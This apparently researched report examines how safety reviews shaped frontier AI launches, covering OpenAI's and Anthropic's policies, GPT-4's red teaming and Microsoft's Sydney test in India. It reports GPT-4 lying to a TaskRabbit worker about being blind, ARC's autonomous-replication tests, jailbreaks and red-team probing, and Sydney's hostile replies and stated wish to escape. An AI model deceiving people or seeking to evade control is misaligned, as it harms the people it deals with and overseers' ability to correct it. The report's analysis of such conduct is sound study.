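# Safety reviews and frontier AI launches: the documented cases

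## What a release review is and how to tell whether it mattered

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Before a developer releases one to the public, it normally carries out a release review, an internal process for judging whether the model is safe enough to deploy and on what conditions. Reviewers look for everyday harms, such as abusive or false answers, and for rarer, much larger ones, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers often publish some of the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

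In the United States, release reviews were at first based on companies' promises. More than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. The company that hopes to profit from a launch also runs the review, and most communication between its testers and executives stays private. When a model comes out late, or on time amid staff complaints, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the review affected the timing. It helps to know first who inside the company can block a launch.

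### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a review in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The policy ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms separately. The framework tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

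The review starts with a trained model that the company wants to release. If it is unclear whether the framework covers the model, for instance because it is a modest update of an older one, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. The SAG consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments who read the test results and advise the top executives. Whether the framework covers a model is one of the few things the group decides outright.

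Next, staff run automated capability tests with warning levels fixed in advance. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that may involve outside evaluators, laboratory studies and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully. Red teamers report their findings but have no vote on the launch.

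If the model needs safeguards, engineers train it to refuse harmful requests, build monitors that catch misuse, or limit who gets access. Testers then attack the safeguards. OpenAI used to re-run the capability tests on the safeguarded model, but it now calls that approach flawed and measures how well each safeguard works instead. Staff write up the results in a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could still happen and the risk that remains.

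After receiving both reports, the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. OpenAI has also said that the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has addressed their safety concerns.

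So an adverse report is not binding. The testers and the SAG make recommendations, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision if it knows enough to see a reason to.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one to move from research into use by employees and another to reach customers. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which leaves open whether all of them are.

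### The policies and bodies behind the cases

The Preparedness Framework has changed over time, so which version applied on a given date often matters. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in it. Under that version, each model received a risk score in each category, and only models scoring "medium" or below after safeguards could be released, as quoted in MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The SAG was to send its reports to leadership and the board "concurrently", as quoted by ETV Bharat. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises the board's committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for reports, which is a weaker guarantee that bad news will reach the board.

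In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, dropping the "low" and "medium" levels and keeping two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may deploy a model with High capability once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified them.

The same revision introduced a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that Max Tegmark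 of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, saw a race to the bottom speeding up, and that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Their criticism doesn't address the conditions, which OpenAI wrote with that race in mind. Still, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the most important condition, the one about overall risk. A rival's launch can therefore lead OpenAI to require weaker safeguards for a model, as well as add pressure to release it sooner.

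In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is a separate body, shared by OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and cloud supplier. It is responsible for approving deployments of OpenAI's most capable models. Microsoft (2023), in a submission for the British government's AI Safety Summit, wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021. It also wrote that they had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would presumably include building it into another product. The DSB is therefore about two years older than the SAG, and approval from one does not count as approval from the other. A witness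 who mentions only "the safety board" could mean either, so it is necessary to establish which one before relying on the account.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call Anthropic the first company to publish such a framework and count 11 that followed. The early versions matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Under the second version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, made the final decision on whether a model had come too close to a threshold.

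Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It argued that a developer who stops alone falls behind less careful ones and can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund point out that the pledge had always been conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. They also report Anthropic's argument that the pledge gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. This argument bears on every company's reviews, because people are less likely to record a finding when a rule attaches such consequences to it.

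Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of Risk Reports every three to six months, which would give its reasons for going ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve a report when the decision rests partly on the model adding little to existing risk. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and later that month it authorised the Trust to request outside review of the reports. Any decision to hold a model back after February 2026 must therefore be explained by something other than the old pledge.

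### A test for influence

A review can *delay* a launch past its planned date. It can *alter* the launch, when the company changes the model or adds a safeguard, or *restrict* it, when only some people get the model or some of its abilities stay switched off. Releasing a model to a limited group before or instead of the public is called staged release. A review can also *cancel* the launch or leave it *unchanged*. Several of these outcomes can happen at once.

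The review itself can also go wrong. A company *skips* a review when it launches a model without one that its own rules require, and *compresses* one when it gives testers less time than the work needs. Executives *overrule* a review when they launch against its advice. Someone *misreports* a review when they give a false account of what it found or of whether the model needed one. These faults are not equally serious. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the chief executive to overrule the SAG, but launching a covered model without any capability tests would violate it. A compressed review may still find a problem that stops a launch.

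To say that a review influenced a launch, one needs an answer to four questions:

1. Was there a finding? Somebody must have learned something about the model, or about a gap in the testing, that counted against launching as planned.
2. Did the finding reach the person who decides?
3. Did the decision change?
4. Would it have changed anyway, for commercial or technical reasons?

In an invented case, a company plans to launch a model on 3 June. On 12 May its red team reports that 31 of 200 attempts got the model to give working instructions for breaking into a hospital's computer network. The advisory group recommends a filter and a retest, and the chief executive reads the memo and agrees. The company releases the model with the filter on 24 June and announces that it took three extra weeks for safety.

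The first three answers are yes. Suppose, though, that the data centre for the new customers was never going to be ready before 22 June. Then 19 of the 21 days of delay would have happened without the review, but the filter would not have been added. So the review changed the launch and delayed it by two days at most, and the announcement is misleading, though nothing in it is strictly invented. If the memo had gone no further than the advisory group's chair, the review would have produced a finding but had no influence on the launch, whatever its date.

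The fourth question is the hardest to answer because it is about something that did not happen. The most useful evidence is usually a plan or decision record that predates the finding. Often there is none, and then we can only say that the review may have been one of several sufficient causes.

A review can also influence a release before the final meeting. Under OpenAI's framework, staff begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination. Engineers who expect a hard review may fix a problem months ahead of it. The executives then have nothing left to change, and the review appears to have had no effect, even though engineers fixed the problem because they expected it.

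For the same reason, a completed review that changes nothing is not by itself a failure. If the model is safe enough, it should launch as planned. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place, and if that is right, most sound reviews will have no visible effect. A review matters if a bad result could have changed the decision, which requires that the testers had time to find one and that the decision was still open when they reported. One unchanged launch is almost no evidence either way, but a long run of them, with known findings set aside each time, would be considerable evidence that the reviews could not change the decision.

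### What each kind of source can establish

An internal document, such as a test report or an email, is the best evidence of what people knew and when. If it lists its recipients, it also helps with the second question, although it doesn't show whether they read it. It is weaker evidence of motive. OpenAI's framework commits the company to recording the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so these records should exist, but the company chooses what to publish and may redact or summarise it.

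Sworn testimony carries a penalty for lying, and lawyers can press the witness, but it is still limited by what the witness knows. In May 2026 a federal court heard the recorded deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against the company. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, recounts her testimony that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her that the legal department had cleared a model to bypass a safety board. Murati has first-hand knowledge of what Altman told her and whether she believed him, but not of what the lawyers had said. Harrison Dupré took the exchange from The Verge, a technology news site, so the two articles count as one source.

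An insider who makes a claim under their own name risks their reputation, and readers can check what job they held and whether they might have a grudge or a stake in the matter. But named insiders often speak in general terms. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That is evidence about the company's priorities, but it proves little about any single launch.

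Anonymous insiders tend to give more specific accounts, but these are harder to check. Readers have to trust the reporter that the sources were in a position to know, and can't tell whether three sources saw the same event or heard about it from one colleague. Such accounts are most credible when the other side confirms part of them. For example, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week, and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the timeframe but insisted that it had been enough.

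A company statement reliably shows what the company is willing to be held to. It is weak evidence that a review went well, but stronger evidence of a fault the company admits. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. There is little reason to doubt either admission, but more reason to want a second opinion on Anthropic's view that the risk was minimal.

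Company statements and press reports can also conflict. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, then added OpenAI's flat denial. Both sides agreed that separate senior staff now handled biological and cyber risks, and much of the disagreement was over whether to call that arrangement a team.

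All of this evidence is stronger when it has independent corroboration from a source that did not get its information from the first one. Ten articles that repeat the same leak count as one source. Outside evaluators could in principle provide this corroboration. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of its safety practices. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. As it stands, the assessors may be able to confirm that a finding existed, but they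 cannot read the messages in which executives and staff discuss what to do about it.

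## GPT-4: the months of testing before March 2023

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The model was a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT had launched on. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the summer before and said it had spent months since then making the model safer. Its documents describe in some detail what the safety work changed in the model, but they offer much less evidence that this work determined the launch date. Some people took OpenAI's account to mean that it had held back a finished product for safety's sake, and journalists later compared shorter reviews with those months of work.

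### From the end of training to the launch

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which the company released with the model and has since revised. OpenAI writes that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. It presumably means pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, because engineers kept retraining the model's behaviour for months afterwards. In the same month, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts as red teamers and gave at least some business customers a private preview. It launched ChatGPT in November. Staff ran adversarial tests on the release version of GPT-4 on 10 March 2023, four days before the public launch. Some people had already used GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing without knowing it.

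OpenAI has given different figures for the length of the safety work. In the launch announcement, it said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, which means repeatedly testing and retraining it to behave as intended. In a later statement on its approach to safety, OpenAI described "more than 6 months" of work across the organisation after training finished. An early version of the system card gave eight months for "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", but OpenAI changed the figure in that sentence to six in the revised version.

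The dates explain most of the discrepancy. Training ended in August, six and a half to seven and a half months before 14 March, depending on the day, so "more than 6 months" fits the whole interval. Eight is too many, unless August and March are counted as full months. Six is either the interval rounded down or a period that began in mid-September. When OpenAI revised the sentence, it added a footnote saying that certain safety work had begun "even earlier", which lends some support to the later start. The footnote's example is the testing of earlier checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training.

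None of the figures covers testing alone. Fortune (2023) summarized an account given at the time of the launch by Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, as six months of fine-tuning "for safety and ease-of-use". Some of that time therefore went into improving the product, and calling it six months of safety testing overstates what OpenAI claimed.

### What the outside testers found

OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, education, healthcare, economics and alignment research. OpenAI acknowledges that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced which risks they looked for.

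The experts worked mainly with GPT-4-early, OpenAI's name for an early version trained to follow instructions but given few safeguards. OpenAI calls the released version GPT-4-launch. Testers also got versions from in between, with safeguards still under development. A harmful answer from a pre-release version doesn't show what the public would have received.

Testers found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in a short piece of code but was poor at building working attacks from them. It was better at deception. Given background on a target, it could write a realistic phishing email, which tricks the recipient into giving up a password or opening a dangerous file. On weapons, the experts worried mainly about the time GPT-4 could save. Gaulkin (2023) reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that it could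 gather public but hard-to-find information and put it in terms a non-expert could follow.

One red teamer connected GPT-4 to tools for searching scientific papers, looking up molecules, planning syntheses and checking what suppliers sold. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that anyone with the right account could order. When the red teamer tried to buy one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address. The parcel still arrived at the red teamer's home, and OpenAI could not establish why. OpenAI noted that someone could repeat the procedure starting from a dangerous compound.

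The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the test most closely related to the catastrophic risks in later policies. It tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which meant earning money, setting up copies of itself on other computers and making itself harder to shut down, without human help. ARC placed the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then gave the model tasks such as phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs.

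In the best-known example, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then replied to the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Even so, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating autonomously.

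That result had serious limits. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and extra training for the tasks might have improved its performance. ARC also never had the final version, GPT-4-launch, which handled longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. Both abilities matter for this kind of task. OpenAI described its evidence on this risk as preliminary when it released the model, writing that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could judge it reliably.

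### How the model changed before launch

Engineers shaped the release version mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first trained GPT-4 to imitate example answers written by paid workers. The workers also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and engineers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then trained GPT-4 further to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI could make the model refuse more by instructing the workers to rank refusals highly for certain kinds of request.

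GPT-4 could still give harmful answers where the workers' instructions were vague, and elsewhere it refused harmless requests. To correct both faults, OpenAI had a copy of GPT-4 classify each answer against a written rubric, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. Engineers rewarded refusals on prompts known to be harmful and answers on prompts known to be safe. To teach the model the boundary between harmful and safe requests, they had models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked almost the same.

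Some of the training prompts came from the red teamers. OpenAI also collected extra data on requests for dangerous chemicals after the experts' tests, so the findings did affect what its engineers built. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes paired answers from the early and released models. The early model gave steps for making a dangerous chemical at home and for building a bomb, while the released one refused both requests. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, the early model refused and lectured the user about health, while the released one listed places to buy them. OpenAI used the same tools for this last fix, which made the product more pleasant as much as it made it safer.

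The examples show that the behaviour changed but not how often, since OpenAI says it cherry-picked those in the system card. Its measurements are more systematic:

- **Disallowed requests.** On a set of challenging prompts, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. For every 100 such requests that GPT-3.5 answered, GPT-4 would have answered about 18.
- **Sensitive requests.** On subjects such as medical advice and self-harm, GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often than GPT-3.5.
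- **Toxic text.** On RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of 100,000 sentence fragments, GPT-4 continued the fragment with toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5.
- **Factual accuracy.** GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own tests, which staff had designed to catch false statements about the world. On a separate measure, of whether the model invents things that are not in a text it has been given, the gain was 29 points.

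On its product page, OpenAI says GPT-4 is "40% more likely to produce factual responses". This may be the 19-point gain expressed in relative terms, since 19 points would be a 40% rise if the older model scored about 48%.

All of these results compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, so they don't isolate what OpenAI achieved between August and March. GPT-4 was a larger model trained on more data, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI's technical staff told Fortune that this seemed to account for part of the gain in accuracy. TruthfulQA, a public test that pairs true answers with tempting false ones, offers a better comparison. GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test before RLHF, and much better afterwards. OpenAI puts its accuracy at around 60%, against 30% for an earlier version.

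OpenAI warned that, despite the safeguards, users could still get forbidden content with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's training, and that it would have to keep monitoring for abuse after launch. Even so, by the test for influence, the safety work clearly altered the launch.

### Forecasters who advised waiting

The clearest case for launching GPT-4 later was OpenAI's concern that the release would contribute to a race in which developers lower their safety standards and release stronger models sooner. OpenAI called this "acceleration risk". To estimate it, the company recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how launch plans that differed in timing, publicity and method of sale would affect concrete signs of a race. In its technical report, OpenAI credits four people, including Daniel Kokotajlo, with work on "acceleration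 forecasting".

The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and launching it with less publicity than its 2020 predecessor, GPT-3. These were predictions, not recommendations, but OpenAI had named acceleration as a danger and asked how to reduce it, so in practice they amounted to advice.

OpenAI didn't take the further six months. It gives no specific reason, saying only that the launch balanced reducing risk against enabling good uses and learning from real use. On publicity, it says it had learned from recent launches that a quiet release may do little good when people can easily try a new ability for themselves. It presumably meant ChatGPT, which it had presented as a modest research preview and which became a sensation.

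As far as anyone outside OpenAI can see, the forecasters' finding did not change the launch plan. There might have been a decent reason for this. OpenAI doesn't publish the forecasters' numbers, so the predicted benefit of waiting could have been tiny, and it calls the method experimental. It also writes that acceleration risk was one reason it had already spent six months on safety work, and its leaders may have felt that this was enough. But this is the only finding in the public record for which the remedy was more time before launch. Engineers could retrain the model to fix a bad answer about chemicals, but retraining would not have slowed OpenAI's competitors.

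### What the red teamers say

The most detailed account from a tester, Nathan Labenz's November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, is much less flattering than OpenAI's. Labenz writes that he received GPT-4 in August 2022 as a customer, through his company Waymark. He was astonished by it, asked whether he could join a safety review, then spent two months on the red team, working 80 hours a week by his own estimate.

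Labenz found the project "wasn't up to par". Only half of the roughly 30 participants were engaged, and most had little skill at getting good results from a language model. As a result, he writes, they kept underestimating GPT-4. OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback. GPT-4-early would help with anything. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and gave names. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories, but the model still failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

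Labenz's figure of 30 participants and OpenAI's figure of 50 experts could both be right, since recruitment began in August, Labenz left in the autumn, and OpenAI may have added people after that. Headcount is also a poor measure of effort. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who tested GPT-4 for military risks, told Gaulkin that she had spent about 10 hours on it directly, mostly with the version without safeguards. Labenz's two months would come to around 700 hours.

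Labenz told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4 because he expected it to do far more good than harm. But he complained that the company didn't have the model under control, and that nothing about the red team suggested it would control the model's successors either. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions that GPT-4 must meet before release, and the staff told him they couldn't comment. OpenAI had no Preparedness Framework at the time, so he couldn't find the answer in a published rule.

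Labenz then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. More than two months after Labenz had got access to GPT-4 as a customer, this director had seen a demonstration of the model and heard that it was strong, but had not used it. Another red teamer told OpenAI about the conversation. The company removed Labenz from the project, saying it had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI. According to Labenz, OpenAI's team also told the director that he could not be trusted, and the director thanked him and said she would handle the matter internally.

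If this account is right, a tester tried to get a finding to OpenAI's board, which oversees the chief executive, and the company discredited him when he did. The account is more believable because Labenz put his name to it, had worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI, and included details that weaken his own case. He wrote that ChatGPT, released a few weeks later, had far better safeguards than those he had tested, and that it was a good sign OpenAI had tried them on a weaker model first. He gave OpenAI "a ton of credit" overall, but noted that one of his original phishing prompts still worked on GPT-4 long after the launch.

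This is still only Labenz's account. He doesn't name the director, and his essay contains no comment from OpenAI, whose stated reason for removing him would be legitimate if he had broken a confidentiality rule. The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* and a later interview by 80,000 Hours both rely on Labenz, so they add detail but don't independently corroborate his account. His knowledge also stops in the autumn of 2022. He can show that one director knew little about GPT-4 four or five months before the launch, but the board could have learned much more by March.

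Other testers were calmer about the model, though several wanted more testing. Kahn "didn't think it was that scary" and considered the work a worthwhile exploratory exercise. Heather Frase tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, and argued for testing systems in operation because they behave differently in real use, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she worked. Her argument gained some force soon after the launch, when OpenAI introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT act through outside services such as travel sites. The red teamer Dan Hendrycks told the Financial Times (2023) that plug-ins risked taking humans "out of the loop".

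Aviv Ovadya, also on the red team, called for more robust testing in an interview for Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023). In remarks quoted in Futurism's *How About a Break?*, he argued that companies had few incentives to do red teaming and even fewer to slow their releases enough to leave time for it.

### Did the review set the date?

In its published accounts, OpenAI doesn't mention giving up an earlier launch date because of something its testers found. All it told the red teamers about the schedule was that the launch would not come right away and that they didn't have the final version. Because it told them this while they were still testing, it probably planned a long interval from the start.

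Even if OpenAI planned the six months in advance, it may have done so out of caution, because it expected its testers to find problems. OpenAI said that acceleration risk was one reason for the interval, which supports this reading. But it said so afterward, and it also used the months for other purposes.

A web forum comment headed *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months* offers the most obvious alternative explanation, which is that the interval may simply have been how long it took to make the raw model useful, with red teaming going on alongside and adding little delay. The commenter admits to guessing. Labenz's account counts against the strong form of this idea, because in August OpenAI was showing business customers a version that he already preferred to a search engine. That version was crude, but OpenAI could probably have sold something that autumn.

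It is more plausible that OpenAI spent some of the months before launch improving the model, partly for commercial reasons. The released model could handle longer texts than the ones ARC tested, and OpenAI credits a whole team with the long-context work. In a customer interview, OpenAI staff told Labenz that earlier models had not been strong enough to break through in knowledge work, and that they did not know whether this one would. A company with that doubt has commercial reasons to keep improving a model before launch.

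Safety work and product work are hard to separate here. Businesses don't want a model that insults their customers or invents facts. *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) was published the month GPT-4 launched. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to make fewer false statements partly on answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as wrong, which it could not have had before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Some of what made the March version safer therefore depended on launching another product first. The time before the launch was useful, but this doesn't show that OpenAI delayed GPT-4 in order to collect those answers.

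Computing capacity looks like a weaker explanation for the launch date. ITPro's *OpenAI announces multimodal GPT-4 promising “human-level performance”* reports that paying ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4 on launch day, while software developers had to join a waiting list and OpenAI admitted a select few as it scaled up capacity. OpenAI launched even though it lacked the capacity to admit every developer, which suggests that it had not been waiting for enough computers. The waiting list also suggests that not every staged release is a safety measure.

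The last weeks before the launch are the best evidence of how much the review could affect the date, and they suggest it did not have much influence. ARC had not tested the final model. Staff ran their recorded adversarial test of the release version four days before the launch, which would have left little time to fix a serious new problem, though they had tested similar versions earlier. The forecasters had predicted a benefit from waiting. Any of these could have justified a postponement, but OpenAI launched with all three unresolved.

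## Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without safety board approval

In late 2022, months before OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on Bing users in India. Several people who worked at OpenAI say it did so without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which the two companies had set up to approve such deployments. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India but later reportedly confirmed it. Almost everything else in the story comes from OpenAI's side, and people who retell it tend to merge claims supported by very different amounts of evidence.

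### Complaints on a Microsoft forum

Microsoft was testing chatbots in India long before GPT-4 existed. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) quotes Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston, who said "Sydney" was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. Sydney's presence in India therefore doesn't show that Microsoft tested GPT-4 there.

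The bot seems to have changed in 2022. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) says that OpenAI shared a new GPT model with Microsoft that summer. It also cites unnamed sources who told The Verge that the first versions of Sydney had much less personality and that this improved only late in the year. The timing fits GPT-4, which finished training in August. Microsoft also had a practical reason to try the model on real people. Its *Building the New Bing* describes a dispute between staff who wanted to keep classic search and staff who wanted conversation, with each team defending its view using the kind of query that suited it.

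On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after the user compared it to another robot. When the user threatened to report it, the bot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed". Semafor reported that another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes an exchange dated 5 December in which the bot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. Elon Musk had bought the company in October, but when the user said so, the bot accused them of spreading disinformation.

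The customer service representative who answered the first complaint asked whether it was about Bing. Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could verify the transcripts, though both thought they resembled what American users saw later. The transcripts also don't show which model produced them. An older model could have produced equally rude replies, so GPT-4 may have been running in India without these users encountering it.

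### The launch of the new Bing

Microsoft launched its new Bing in early February 2023 and let people in from a waiting list. Within days, users were posting hostile replies from the bot. In one, it told a person who had asked for showtimes for the second Avatar film that the year was 2022 and that they had "not been a good user". Willison (2023) wrote in *Bing*, a post on his software blog, that this might be one of the most hilariously inappropriate uses of AI so far. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a long conversation in which the bot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and said it wanted to escape from the search engine.

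Microsoft called the product a work in progress and the first week a learning experience, according to ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress*. Jordi Ribas, who ran its search business, wrote that very long chats could confuse the underlying model. The company capped the number of exchanges. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

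He may have been right about the lab, but users in India had apparently discovered the problem eleven weeks before the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and later acknowledged that his team seemed to have missed some cases. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing it. Both men may have been sincere. Someone had reported the problem publicly on Microsoft's own website, but the report didn't reach anyone who could have postponed or changed the launch.

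The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against deploying a chatbot built on the unreleased GPT-4 too early, as relayed by Dixit (2023) in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

On 14 March, minutes after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that the new Bing was running on it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023) reported that anyone who had used the preview in the five weeks since its February launch had already tried an early version of the model. Mehdi's confirmation does not cover what Microsoft had been running in India the year before.

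### Scale and harm

The accounts of the Indian test don't include the number of users, the dates on which Microsoft switched GPT-4 on or off, or the share of Sydney's answers that came from GPT-4 rather than older models. The test may have extended beyond India, since Parakhin spoke of several markets and Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who spotted the forum thread, thought Microsoft had also used the bot in Indonesia.

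The Indian newspaper Madhyamam's report *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* calls India the first country where real users used GPT-4 without knowing it. OpenAI had been showing GPT-4 to business customers such as Nathan Labenz since August 2022, but those customers knew they were trying an unreleased model. Microsoft hadn't told users in India which model it was using, though they knew they were talking to a chatbot.

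The harm that users reported consists of insults and false statements. Nobody in these accounts describes an injury, a financial loss or dangerous instructions.

The commentator Zvi argues in *OpenAI #12* that records of the experiment entered the data on which developers train later models, so that deploying Sydney "plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs". This could happen, since language models do learn from text about earlier chatbots. But hardly anyone noticed the Indian forum thread until the following February, when the American conversations made the front page of the New York Times. If Sydney affected later models, most of the effect presumably came from the Bing launch and the commentary that followed, and Microsoft would have launched Bing with or without the test in India.

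### From Kokotajlo to the courtroom

The accusation about the safety board became public in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division and helped forecast the effects of GPT-4's release, helped organise an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. He told Roose, for an article in the New York Times, that some of OpenAI's staff thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was his only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft denied it. Kokotajlo was reporting what colleagues believed, and according to the letter, confidentiality agreements prevented the signatories from saying more.

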